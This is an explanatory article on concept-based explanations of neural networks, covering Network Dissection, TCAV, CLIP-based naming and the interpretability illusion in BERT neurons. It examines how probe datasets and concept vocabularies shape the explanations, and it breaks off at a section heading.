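# Explaining neural networks through concepts without gradients or without data

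## What a concept-level explanation is and what it needs

A concept-level explanation of a neural network describes what the network computes in terms of properties that people can name, such as "striped", "wheel" or "about music". *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) defines a concept as a high-level attribute of the data whose meaning a human supplies, and contrasts it with raw input features, such as an image's pixels. Most methods for producing these explanations need a collection of example images or texts, and some also need the network's gradients. Newer methods drop one or both of these requirements.

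AlexNet, an early convolutional network for classifying images, illustrates the difference between an attribution map and a concept-level explanation. Suppose it correctly labels a photo of a car. An attribution map, also known as a saliency map, scores each pixel for its importance to the label, and the highest scores might lie around the front wheel. A concept-level explanation identifies what a part of the network responds to. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained AlexNet on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and found a unit selective for wheels. They identified it by taking the photographs that activated it most strongly and examining the regions where it was active. When they switched the unit off, the three classes that lost the most accuracy were all classes in which wheels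 are an important part of the object.

A saliency map concerns one photo, so finding out whether AlexNet relies on wheels in general means looking at many maps and generalising by eye. Even then, high scores around a wheel do not show whether its roundness, its colour or the road beneath it mattered. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested how well people can draw general conclusions from such maps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, some with a caption written into the image, and used each network's accuracy on caption-free pictures to estimate whether it relied more on the picture or the caption. Fifty online workers then judged the same thing from saliency maps. They were right only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were "very confident" about as often when wrong as when right. The test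 was small, with three classes and two kinds of map. The workers did not see a concept-level explanation for comparison, so the result is better evidence against drawing general conclusions from saliency maps than for any particular alternative.

"This unit responds to wheels" is a general claim that an experimenter can test by removing the unit, which should make the network do worse on wheeled things. The claim also assumes that the unit has one meaning, that this meaning has a name, and that the photographs someone looked at are representative. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 for which the first assumption fails. It responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they found no subtle feature common to all of these. Any method that gives each neuron a single name will name this one wrongly or incompletely.

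Researchers also disagree about how often the assumptions hold. Olah and colleagues, who report thousands of hours of study, believe that the typical neuron, or failing that some combination of neurons, is understandable. They acknowledge that many others are deeply skeptical and suspect that apparent object detectors track texture or local structure. A wheel detector and a detector for a texture that usually appears with wheels would respond to nearly the same photographs.

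### Activations, directions, gradients and ablation

A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. In a convolutional network, a "neuron" or "unit" usually means a channel, which applies the same detector at every position of the image and produces a grid of numbers. Researchers often average this grid. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, and a photo of a car produces the activations 3 and 1. If the rest of the network computes the "car" score as twice the first activation plus the second, the photo scores 7.

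A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. With the weights (0.6, 0.8), the photo's activation along the direction is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. A single neuron is also a direction, with weights such as (1, 0). Directions matter because a network may represent a concept through many neurons. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* that most concept methods implicitly assume that concepts lie in low-dimensional subspaces of a layer's activations.

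The gradient, here (2, 1), lists how fast the score changes as each activation changes. The rate of change along the direction (0.6, 0.8), called the directional derivative, is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so a small step in that direction raises the score by twice the step's length.

Ablation means setting something to zero and seeing what changes. Setting the first neuron to zero lowers the score from 7 to 1. To ablate a direction, one subtracts the part of the activations that lies along it: (3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08), which scores 1.8. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) proposes a similar method for erasing several concepts at once. It looks for the activations closest to the original that have no component along any of the erased concepts. If erasing a concept changes the output, the concept was necessary for it.

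So far the gradient and the ablation agree, since the first neuron has a rate of 2 and an activation of 3, and removing it lowers the score by 6. If the score is capped at 5, the photo scores 5 and a small change to either activation leaves it there, so the gradient is zero for both neurons. Ablating the first neuron still lowers the score to 1. The gradient alone would therefore give no importance to the neuron that contributes most of the score. Yeh and colleagues raise a related objection, that gradient-based concept scores assume a first-order relationship between concept and output and so may miss concepts that affect the output non-linearly. Their example is an exclusive-or, where the output depends on the combination of concepts.

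Ablation has a weakness too, because it may put a network in a state that no real input would cause. The second activation above is −1.08, for example, but many networks never produce negative activations in their hidden layers.

Experiments on trained networks also show that overall accuracy can hide a unit's effect on particular classes. Zhou and colleagues ablated a unit selective for beds in a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" dropped by 23% and on "bedroom" by 15%. Even so, the network seldom relies on a single unit to recognize a class. In the scene classifier of *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), removing the four most important of 512 units cut accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing 20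 cut it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### CLIP's shared space and the parts of a transformer

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, that place both in the same vector space. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) explains that training raises the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption and lowers it between that image and the other captions in the batch. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular vectors. After training, one can compare any image with any phrase, even one that was never a class label. However, *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) notes that image vectors and text vectors tend to cluster in separate regions of the space, a well-known problem called the modality gap.

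Gentile and colleagues study a version of CLIP whose image encoder is a transformer, like most language models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are patches of an image or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back. The final vector is therefore the starting vector plus what each component added, so one can study a component by its own contribution. CLIP's image encoder uses an extra token for the image as a whole and projects that token's final vector into the shared space.

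Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head has an attention pattern **A**, which depends on the input and determines which tokens the head reads from. It also has a value-output matrix **W**, which determines what the head takes from those tokens and what it writes into the residual stream. The head's output is **A X W**, where **X** holds the token vectors. Training fixes **W**, so studying it requires no input.

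In a language model, the token embedding is a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and it supplies the starting vectors of the residual stream. The unembedding converts the final residual vector into a score for every possible next token. Multiplying a direction in the residual stream by the unembedding also gives a score for every token, and the highest-scoring tokens suggest roughly what the direction stands for, without any example text. An image encoder has no table of words, but CLIP's projection into the space shared by images and text allows a similar translation into words.

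### Four separate requirements

A method for producing concept-level explanations may need any of the following:

- gradients of the network under explanation;
- labelled concept examples, such as photographs that someone has sorted into striped and not striped;
- unlabelled inputs, which can be any images or texts that the network accepts;
- helper models, meaning other pretrained models that supply names, images or judgements.

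Labelled data is much harder to obtain than unlabelled data. Network Dissection, an early method for naming neurons, relied on a dataset in which annotators had marked concepts pixel by pixel, whereas unlabelled photographs are available in almost any quantity. A paper that describes its method as working "without data" may mean only that the method needs no labelled data, so this is worth checking.

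Here, "gradient-free" means that the method never differentiates the output of the explained network. Outsiders still may not be able to apply the method through a public interface, because recording activations, ablating neurons and reading weights all require access to the network's internals. The method may also train a small classifier on the activations, even though that training uses its own gradients.

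A concept-level explanation method can need gradients, data, both or neither, and there are published methods of each kind. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), by Kim and colleagues, needs both. It finds a concept's direction from example images and then takes the directional derivative of a class score along it. CLIP-Dissect, by Oikarinen and Weng, needs only data. It runs unlabelled images through the network and uses CLIP to find the word that best fits a neuron's activations. *DEXTER*, by Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), needs only gradients. It follows them back through the classifier to adjust a text prompt for an image generator until the generated images activate the chosen neuron or class. Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads (SITH), by Gentile and colleagues, needs neither and breaks down the value-output matrices of CLIP's attention heads.

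| Method | Gradients | Labelled concept examples | Unlabelled inputs | Helper models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV, Kim and colleagues | yes | yes | random images for contrast | none |
| CLIP-Dissect, Oikarinen and Weng | no | no | yes | CLIP |
| DEXTER, Carnemolla and colleagues | yes | no | no | BERT (a language model), CLIP's text encoder, Stable Diffusion (an image generator), a vision-language model |
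| SITH, Gentile and colleagues | no | no | no, with one exception | CLIP's text encoder |

The last row has one small exception. To correct for the modality gap, Gentile and colleagues subtract an average image vector that they computed over CC12M, a large collection of captioned images. They don't use any CC12M image to name a concept, but a different collection would give a slightly different average.

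The last column matters more. TCAV demands the most from the user but needs no helper, while DEXTER requires no data collection from the user but relies on four pretrained models. Much of the need for data has shifted from the user to the training of the helpers. SITH avoids most of this only because the network it explains already comes with a matching text encoder, which an ordinary classifier lacks.

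### Where data enters an explanation

A network's weights depend on its training data, and a good explanation should reflect that. It is a problem when data the network never learned from also shapes the explanation, which happens through three choices.

A concept-level explanation depends partly on the probe dataset, the images or texts that someone runs through the finished network. A unit that detects wheels can't be recognized as such if all the probe images show food. This effect can be measured on output neurons, whose correct labels are known because they stand for named classes. Oikarinen and Weng scored their labels for such neurons by similarity to the true class names. With the same network and word list, the average score fell from 0.53 to 0.37 when they replaced ImageNet photographs with the small pictures of CIFAR-100. When people assemble the examples for a concept themselves,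 as in TCAV, their expectations also affect the explanation, and Yeh and colleagues warn that such data might encode confirmation bias. Even a small set of examples can have this influence, since Kim and colleagues obtained usable concept directions from as few as 30 images.

A concept-level explanation also needs a concept vocabulary. A method that chooses names from a fixed list cannot give a name that is missing from it, and usually returns the nearest available one. Gentile and colleagues give the example of a direction that represents "a red apple". If the list has only "red" and "apple", a simple nearest match picks one and loses the other. They also found that two common word lists leave out unsafe content, which makes it impossible to identify the parts of CLIP that represent nudity or violence. DEXTER's vocabulary is less obvious because nobody wrote it as a list of concepts. It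 consists of the tokens that BERT and CLIP share, since the prompt can contain no others.

The third influence is the helper model's training data. If CLIP learned from captions that seldom mention some property, its text encoder may represent the word for that property poorly, and a neuron that detects the property may get another name. Similarly, an image generator may rarely draw a cue that a classifier relies on. This influence is the hardest to examine because a user can change the training data only by replacing the helper, whereas swapping the probe images or the word list and rerunning the method takes minutes. Even a replacement may have the same gaps if it was trained on similar material from the web.

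## One scene classifier explained with two image collections

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tests how much the probe dataset shapes an explanation by keeping the network and the method fixed and changing only the images. The network was a ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network trained to sort photographs into the 365 kinds of scene in the Places365 collection. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained it once with ADE20K (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images), two collections in which annotators have marked objects and their parts. Network Dissection (which names neurons), the concept directions used in TCAV, and a simple regression each gave very different explanations with the two collections.

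### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, name a neuron by comparing the places where it is active with the places where annotators have marked a concept. Their probe dataset, Broden, merges several labelled collections, including ADE and Pascal, and covers 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, while scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. The method has five steps:

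1. Run every image through the network and record the neuron's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed, counting all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge the neuron's coarse grid of activations to the size of the image by interpolation, and keep the pixels above the threshold. These pixels are the neuron's mask.
4. For each concept, measure how well the mask overlaps with the regions that annotators marked.
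5. Give the neuron the concept with the best overlap, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU). If M(x) is the neuron's mask in image x, and L(x) is the region marked with the concept, then

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|,

where the bars count pixels. The sums run over the images that have labels of the concept's category, such as textures.

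Suppose a neuron's masks cover 1,000 pixels in total. Annotators marked 4,000 pixels as "car", 600 of which lie in the masks, so the IoU for "car" is 600 / (1,000 + 4,000 − 600) = 0.14. They marked 800 pixels as "wheel", 500 of which lie in the masks, so the IoU for "wheel" is 500 / (1,000 + 800 − 500) = 0.38. The neuron gets the name "wheel". If nobody had marked wheels, it would get the name "car".

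The threshold of 0.04 is lenient, since a mask and a marked region of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area. The activation threshold is relative, so every neuron counts as active at 0.5% of positions, whatever the images show. If a collection contains no pool tables, a neuron that detects pool tables still gets a mask. That mask covers whatever activates the neuron most in the available images, and the method names the neuron after that instead.

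Network Dissection needs only forward passes, not gradients. Bau and colleagues asked people to rate the names it gave to neurons in an AlexNet trained on scenes. They used only neurons for which raters had agreed with an earlier human description. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the method's names and 91% of names written by people. In the first layer, which responds to simple colours and textures, the figures were 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attribute the 37% to Broden, whose colour and texture concepts could describe only a minority of these neurons.

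Bau and colleagues also tested whether single neurons are worth naming, by replacing a layer's 256 neurons with 256 random combinations of them that preserved all the information. The number of distinct concepts with a matching detector fell by 80%. So in that network at least, concepts line up with individual neurons far more often than with random combinations. A carefully chosen combination might still match a concept better than any single neuron does, and TCAV looks for such combinations.

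### Testing with Concept Activation Vectors

With TCAV, the user starts from a concept rather than a neuron. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", the user collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations of one layer. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction in the layer's activation space that is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points towards the striped examples.

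The second half of the method uses gradients. Let f(x) be the layer's activations for image x, h the function that turns those activations into the score for "zebra", and v the CAV. The sensitivity of the score to the concept is the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.

The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which this number is positive:

TCAV = (number of zebra images with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra images).

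Suppose a layer has two neurons and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). Because the later layers are non-linear, the gradient can differ between photographs. If it is (2, 1), (1, 0), (0.5, −0.1) and (−1, 0.5) for four photographs of zebras, the sensitivities are 2.0, 0.6, 0.22 and −0.2. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score ignores the size of the sensitivities, so 0.22 counts as much as 2.0. It is also affected by gradients that vanish where the output has levelled off. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) avoids this problem by shifting the activations along the CAV and recomputing the output.

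Any two sets of images will produce a CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random images each time. They accept a concept only if a t-test shows that its average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In two widely used image classifiers, concepts that passed this test included red for fire engines and stripes for zebras.

A concept can pass the test and still represent something other than what its name suggests. When Kim and colleagues ranked photographs of stripes by their similarity to a CAV made from photographs of chief executives, the top three all showed pinstripes. The classifier had learned to detect the suits and ties in the example images, along with whatever else distinguishes executives.

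There may also be no flat boundary. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, give the example of a network that separates tigers, lions, cows and zebras well. There need not be a plane that separates the two striped animals from the other two, because tigers and zebras may form separate clusters with the lions and cows between them. Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the vector with a region that can include several clusters, and score a class by the share of its images that fall inside.

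### ADE20K and Pascal as probe datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues found 123 neurons in the ResNet18's penultimate layer that passed the 0.04 threshold with both collections. The table lists five of them.

| Neuron | Name from ADE20K (IoU) | Name from Pascal (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 435 | runway (0.071) | airplane (0.189) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
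| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | TV (0.086) |

The main text reports 60 neurons with very different names, and the appendix reports 69. The longer list includes a few pairs of names that could be considered loosely related, such as "car" and "bus" or "desk" and "TV monitor". By either count, about half of the neurons changed meaning when the images changed.

One possible explanation is that these neurons respond to several unrelated things, like the neuron Olah and colleagues describe that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. "Pool table" and "horse" could then both be right. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether each neuron's two names both scored above 0.04 in the same collection. This was true for only 7 of the 69 neurons, so they concluded that multiple meanings were not the cause.

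This check is weakened by the two collections using different words for the same things. For 18 of the 69 neurons, the name from Pascal was "bus", "train" or "airplane", and the appendix lists the overlap with that name in ADE20K as exactly zero. But other rows of the appendix show that ADE20K labels these objects "autobus", "railroad train" and "plane". Some of these neurons may well respond to buses in ADE20K too, though not strongly enough for "autobus" to be the best name. A low overlap is also hard to interpret when an object is rare in one collection, as dogs are in ADE20K. Multiple meanings may therefore account for more of the disagreement than the figure of 7 suggests.

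The regression shows the influence of the concept vocabulary even more directly. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a logistic regression to reproduce the network's prediction from each image's labels, without looking inside the network and with a penalty that favours using few concepts. The result is a list of weighted concepts, such as +4.2 for "bed" and −1.5 for "coffee table" in an explanation of "bedroom". For the class "arena/hockey", the top concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20K, but plaything and road with Pascal. For "corn field", they were field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20K, and tire, sky and dog with Pascal.

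A regression can use only the labels it receives, and it will use any label that happens to correlate with the prediction in the images at hand, so this result is not evidence that the network recognizes hockey arenas by their roads. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20K images, so the dog label has far more opportunity to correlate with a prediction in Pascal. The images also differ in framing, which these counts don't measure. Pascal photographs labelled as bedrooms tend to show a person or an animal on a bed and little of the room, whereas ADE20K shows whole bedrooms.

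For Network Dissection and the regression, switching collections changes both the images and the available names. The comparison of CAVs keeps the names the same, because Ramaswamy and colleagues restricted it to 32 concepts that both collections label, each present in more than 1% of the combined images. For each concept, they trained one CAV on each collection and computed the cosine similarity between the two. The average was 0.087, according to the accompanying table. The main text gives 0.078, which is slightly too low, since the 32 values listed in the appendix average 0.0875. The highest value was 0.267, for "ceiling", and the lowest was −0.024, for "rock".

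These cosines are very low. The layer has 512 neurons, and the cosine between two random directions in a 512-dimensional space is typically within about 0.044 of zero. The cosines for 12 of the 32 concepts, including "chair", "wall" and "road", fall in that range. The classifiers still worked on held-out images from their own collection, with an average AUC of 92.0% for ADE20K and 88.1% for Pascal. (The AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random image with the concept above a random image without it.) Different base rates can't fully explain the low cosines, since chairs are about equally common in ADE20K (16.7%) and Pascal (13.5%) and the two chair CAVs had a cosine of only 0.034.

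### How much CAVs vary within one collection

A cosine of 0.09 would mean little if two CAVs trained on different halves of ADE20K were just as dissimilar. Ramaswamy and colleagues don't report this baseline, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the collections and how much from the chance selection of images.

In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) kept the concept examples fixed and redrew only the N random examples, with N between 10 and 300. The variance of the CAV fell roughly in proportion to 1/N in every setting they tested: images, tables, text, and models that combine images with text. They also proved this rate for logistic regression, assuming the CAV settles on a fixed direction as N grows.

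Wenkmann and Garreau's results allow a rough estimate of the missing baseline. For unit vectors, the expected cosine between two independent runs is one minus the variance summed over all components. If their fitted curves refer to unit vectors, two CAVs for the same texture in a ResNet-50, each trained with 300 random examples, would have a cosine of about 0.9 with logistic regression and about 0.5 with the linear support vector machine that the original TCAV code uses by default. Two halves of a collection would agree less, because their concept examples would also differ. These figures indicate only a plausible range, since the network and layers differ from those in the ADE20K and Pascal comparison.

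Correcting for chance requires only the cosines within each collection. Suppose the directions learned from two halves of ADE20K have a cosine of r, and those from two halves of Pascal have a cosine of s. Dividing the cosine between the collections by √(r × s) estimates what it would be without sampling noise. If r and s are both 0.5, the average cosine of 0.0875 becomes 0.175. If both are 0.25, it becomes 0.35. Chance could explain the entire difference between the collections only if the cosines within each collection were no higher than about 0.09. That seems unlikely for logistic regressions trained on thousands of images, so the collections probably do yield different directions. How different is uncertain, but anyone with the code could measure it by splitting each collection in two.

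### Whether different CAVs change the TCAV score

People who use TCAV usually report scores, but Ramaswamy and colleagues compared only the vectors. Very different vectors can produce the same score. Suppose two neurons both become more active when there is sky in a photograph. The first neuron separates the examples best in one collection, which gives the CAV (1, 0), and the second does in the other, which gives (0, 1). The cosine between these vectors is zero. If the gradient of a class score is (2, 1), the sensitivities are 2 and 1, both positive, so the TCAV scores agree. If the gradient is (2, −1), the sensitivities are 2 and −1, so the scores disagree completely.

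In this ResNet18, only one linear layer lies between the penultimate layer and the class scores, so a class has the same gradient for every image. Its sensitivity to a concept is therefore positive for all images or for none, and each TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. If gradients pointed in random directions, two CAVs with a cosine of 0.0875 would give the same score about 53% of the time, which is close to chance. They may agree more often in practice because gradients aren't random. The score for "bedroom", for example, very likely rises along any direction related to beds. This could be checked by multiplying each CAV by the weights of the last layer and comparing the scores for all 11,680 combinations of the 32 concepts and 365 classes. Until someone does this, the low cosines are a reason to doubt TCAV scores from a single probe dataset but don't show that the scores are wrong.

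In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network to detect melanoma in photographs of skin and made CAVs for features that dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks. For contrast, they used either random images or images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature. The choice changed how the CAVs related to each other, but the TCAV scores looked much the same either way. With the expert-labelled images, the CAVs for features with opposite meanings were often the most similar. For example, the CAV for regular vascular structures had a positive cosine (0.11) only with the one for irregular vascular structures. This pattern disappeared with random images.

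That agreement is not reassuring, because with random images as the contrast, the classifiers were right only 50–65% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. With the expert labels they reached 60–75%, but Nicolson and colleagues suspect that opposite features gave similar results because they shared the same contrasting images. They conclude that neither set of CAVs can give meaningful scores for these features. A TCAV score can therefore be stable and agree with medical expectations even when its vector doesn't represent the concept.

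TCAV scores can also vary when the CAV hardly changes. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the scores often stops falling as the number of random examples grows, even though the CAV keeps getting more stable. They attribute this to images whose sensitivity is close to zero, because a slight change in the CAV can flip the sign and change whether the image is counted. They warn that a user may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Using more random images per run will not reliably fix this, but averaging over runs will, since the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of independent runs. Given a fixed supply of random images, they recommend dividing it among many runs for a stable TCAV score, but putting as many images as possible into each run for a stable CAV. Averaging can't remove the influence of the image collection, though, because every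 run draws on the same one.

The choice of layer can also cause disagreement. Nicolson and colleagues tested 16 concepts on 6 classes in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and measured how consistently the significant scores in different layers agreed in direction. A value of 1 means that all layers agree, and 0 that they are evenly split. The average was 0.868, but 14% of the cases scored 0.5 or lower. In one of the last layers, for example, stripes appeared to raise the output for the classes "tiger" and "leopard", while the scores in earlier layers suggested no sensitivity. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the CAVs in different layers capture different components of the same concept. They recommend testing several layers, whereas the comparison of ADE20K and Pascal used one.

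### Concepts that are harder to learn than the classes

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" assumes that the network can recognize a toilet. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by training linear classifiers for the concepts on the features of a ResNet18. They scored these classifiers and the scene classifier by normalized average precision. This measures how many of a classifier's top-ranked images are correct, calculated as if each concept or class occurred in one image out of 365. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden and 37.5% for the scene classes. In a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, the median was 2.3% for concepts describing the birds and 65.9% for the species.

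These numbers are compatible with the AUC of around 90% for the CAV classifiers. A classifier that finds 90% of the images with a concept and wrongly flags 10% of the others has a good AUC. But if the concept occurs in one image out of 365, only about 2% of the flagged images contain it.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found the same problem in the individual explanations. They examined ten scene classes and the five most important concepts for each, according to a method that breaks a prediction down into concept vectors. Every class had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while its concepts ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" down to 9.6% for "screen door". Exceptions included "tennis court" (74.0%), which was easier to learn than the type of arena it helped to explain (38.8%).

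Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. Their comparison is somewhat biased against the concepts, because the whole network was trained on scene classes, whereas each concept got only a linear classifier on top of existing features, sometimes with little more than ten positive examples. A network might also make a reliable prediction by combining several cues that are unreliable alone. Still, if screen doors can barely be detected from a network's features, it is hard to believe that the network identifies bathrooms by first detecting screen doors. A correlation between the two labels is a more likely explanation.

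People also have trouble with the concepts. In a study with 125 online workers, Ramaswamy and colleagues showed participants photographs and explanations of four scene classes. Each explanation was a weighted sum of concepts. Participants ticked the concepts they saw in a photograph, the interface added up the weights for each class, and the class with the highest total was taken as the prediction of the network's answer. A comparison group saw ten example images per class instead of concepts.

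| Explanation | Concepts recognized | Correct predictions | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

With four classes, guessing would be right 25% of the time, so all the explanations helped. But the concepts had little or no advantage over example images and took longer to use. The groups had 25 or 50 members, and the results within each group had standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points, so a difference of five points could easily be due to chance. The test also favoured the concepts, because it included only photographs for which the correct labels would have led to the correct answer.

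When asked how many concepts they preferred in an explanation, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64, so Ramaswamy and colleagues propose an upper limit of 32. This limit reflects preference more than performance, since predictions were about as accurate with 32 concepts as with 8. The participants had little background in machine learning, and Ramaswamy and colleagues note that developers looking for a fault might accept longer explanations. Some methods use hundreds of concepts, which is far more than most people want to read.

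### Matching the probe dataset to the training data

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset whose images resemble the network's training images. To measure the resemblance, they propose replacing the network's last layer with a new one, training it on the probe images to reproduce the original predictions, and checking how often it does. The new layer matched 75.7% of the predictions with ADE20K and 63.7% with Pascal. They regard these figures as an upper bound on how much of the network's behaviour an explanation based on each collection can capture.

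"Upper bound" is too strong, because the original last layer would match every prediction. The shortfall reflects how much a new layer can learn from the probe images, which depends on their number as well as their content. ADE20K has about 54 images for each of the 365 scene classes and Pascal has about 28, so part of the gap between them may be due to size. The test seems sound for comparing collections of equal size.

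This test also helps when the training data is secret, as it is for many commercial models. Nobody can match a probe dataset to training data they haven't seen, but the test needs only the network and the candidate images. A user with access to the last layer could try several probe datasets and choose the one with the best result. A good result would not guarantee that the dataset covers everything important, because a dataset that lacks a rare cue the network relies on could still reproduce most predictions. The choice is also limited, as Ramaswamy and colleagues concede, because few large collections have concept labels. Making CAVs from text instead of example images avoids that shortage but makes the explanation depend on another model's training data.

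A closer match can make the explanation worse if the training data is biased. Nicolson and colleagues demonstrate the underlying problem with artificial images of coloured, textured shapes. They trained a network on images in which triangles could be any colour but no other shape was red. One class, "striped triangles", depended only on texture and shape. TCAV gave high scores to "striped" and "triangle", but also to "red". The network had classified all 2,374 images with striped triangles correctly, so it was probably not using colour. The high score for "red" disappeared in a version of the data without the link between red and triangles.

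In images that match this training data, every red shape is also a triangle, so they can't show whether a classifier trained on them has learned red or triangles. Red squares and red circles would separate the two, but a matched probe dataset contains none. The same applies to a real network that has learned a spurious feature. If nearly every hockey arena in the training photographs had a scoreboard, a probe dataset that matched those photographs could not show whether the network depends on the ice, the scoreboard or both.

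The right probe dataset therefore depends on the question. Images like the training data are suitable for finding which concepts the network associates with a class, and images from where the network will be used are suitable for predicting how it will behave there. Separating two concepts that normally occur together requires images that show one without the other, even if the training data contained nothing like them. When it is unclear which of these applies, running the method on more than one collection at least shows which findings depend on the choice. For the class "bedroom", "bed" was the top concept with both ADE20K and Pascal, but the two lists had no other concepts in common.

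## One BERT neuron read through four text collections

The choice of probe dataset affects explanations of language models as well as image classifiers. A common way to interpret a language model's neuron is to run many sentences through the model and read the ten that activate the neuron most. This requires no gradients, labels or helper models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this method on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. The ten sentences often shared an obvious theme, but the theme changed when the sentences came from a different collection.

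Bolukbasi and colleagues' main example is neuron 221 in the last of BERT's 12 layers. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs, including one by Johnny Cash. Among Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, the top sentences described events and began with a date, such as 15 September 1940. In novels, they described someone taking out an object: a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket or a walkie-talkie from a coat. Someone who saw only the Quora questions would probably have concluded that the neuron detects song titles. The researchers call this an interpretability illusion.

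### Neurons compared with random directions

To find out how common the illusion is, Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT without training it further. For each sentence, they kept the 768-number vector that the last layer produces for a marker token at the start of the input. Researchers often use this vector as a summary of the sentence. A neuron here is one coordinate of the vector.

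Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained either the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten sentences drawn at random. They knew which corpus the sentences came from but not whether they were top-activating or random. A pattern could be any shared property, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. Two annotators judged each set, and the table counts the sets in which both found a pattern.

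| Corpus | Sentences | Neurons | Random directions | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 164,246 | 3 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| Wikipedia question-answering text | 58,645 | 8 of 8 | 10 of 12 | 2 of 9 |
| Random Wikipedia text | 203,736 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 9 |
| Novels | 198,085 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| All | 624,712 | 20 of 25 (80%) | 27 of 33 (82%) | 4 of 29 (14%) |

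The most important result is that the top ten sentences for a random direction had a theme as often as those for a neuron. The themes were equally strong, covering on average 6.9 of the ten sentences for random directions and 6.8 for neurons. In a space with 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.04 or less with any particular concept's direction, so it almost certainly doesn't represent that concept. A theme among the top ten is therefore very weak evidence that a neuron represents it. Without the random directions, the 80% for neurons would have looked like good evidence that most of them have a simple meaning.

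Bau and colleagues got the opposite result for AlexNet, whose neurons matched far more concepts than random combinations of them did. The tests differed as well as the networks. Network Dissection lowers a neuron's score for every marked region of a concept that fails to activate it, whereas someone who reads ten top sentences about songs can't tell how many other sentences about songs leave the neuron inactive.

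With only 25 sets for neurons and 33 for random directions, the true rates for the two could differ by about 20 percentage points either way. The gap between both and random sentences is too large to be chance. Requiring two annotators to agree matters because at least one of them found a pattern in 15 of the 29 sets of random sentences, so a single reader would be a poor judge. The six annotators also varied widely, finding between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per set on average.

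Bolukbasi and colleagues also report an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora, but they don't say how many neurons they averaged over. The table accounts for only 25 sets, which would mean one corpus for each of the 25 neurons they report. Either they compared far fewer neurons across corpora, or the average includes annotations that the table leaves out.

### Why almost any direction looks meaningful

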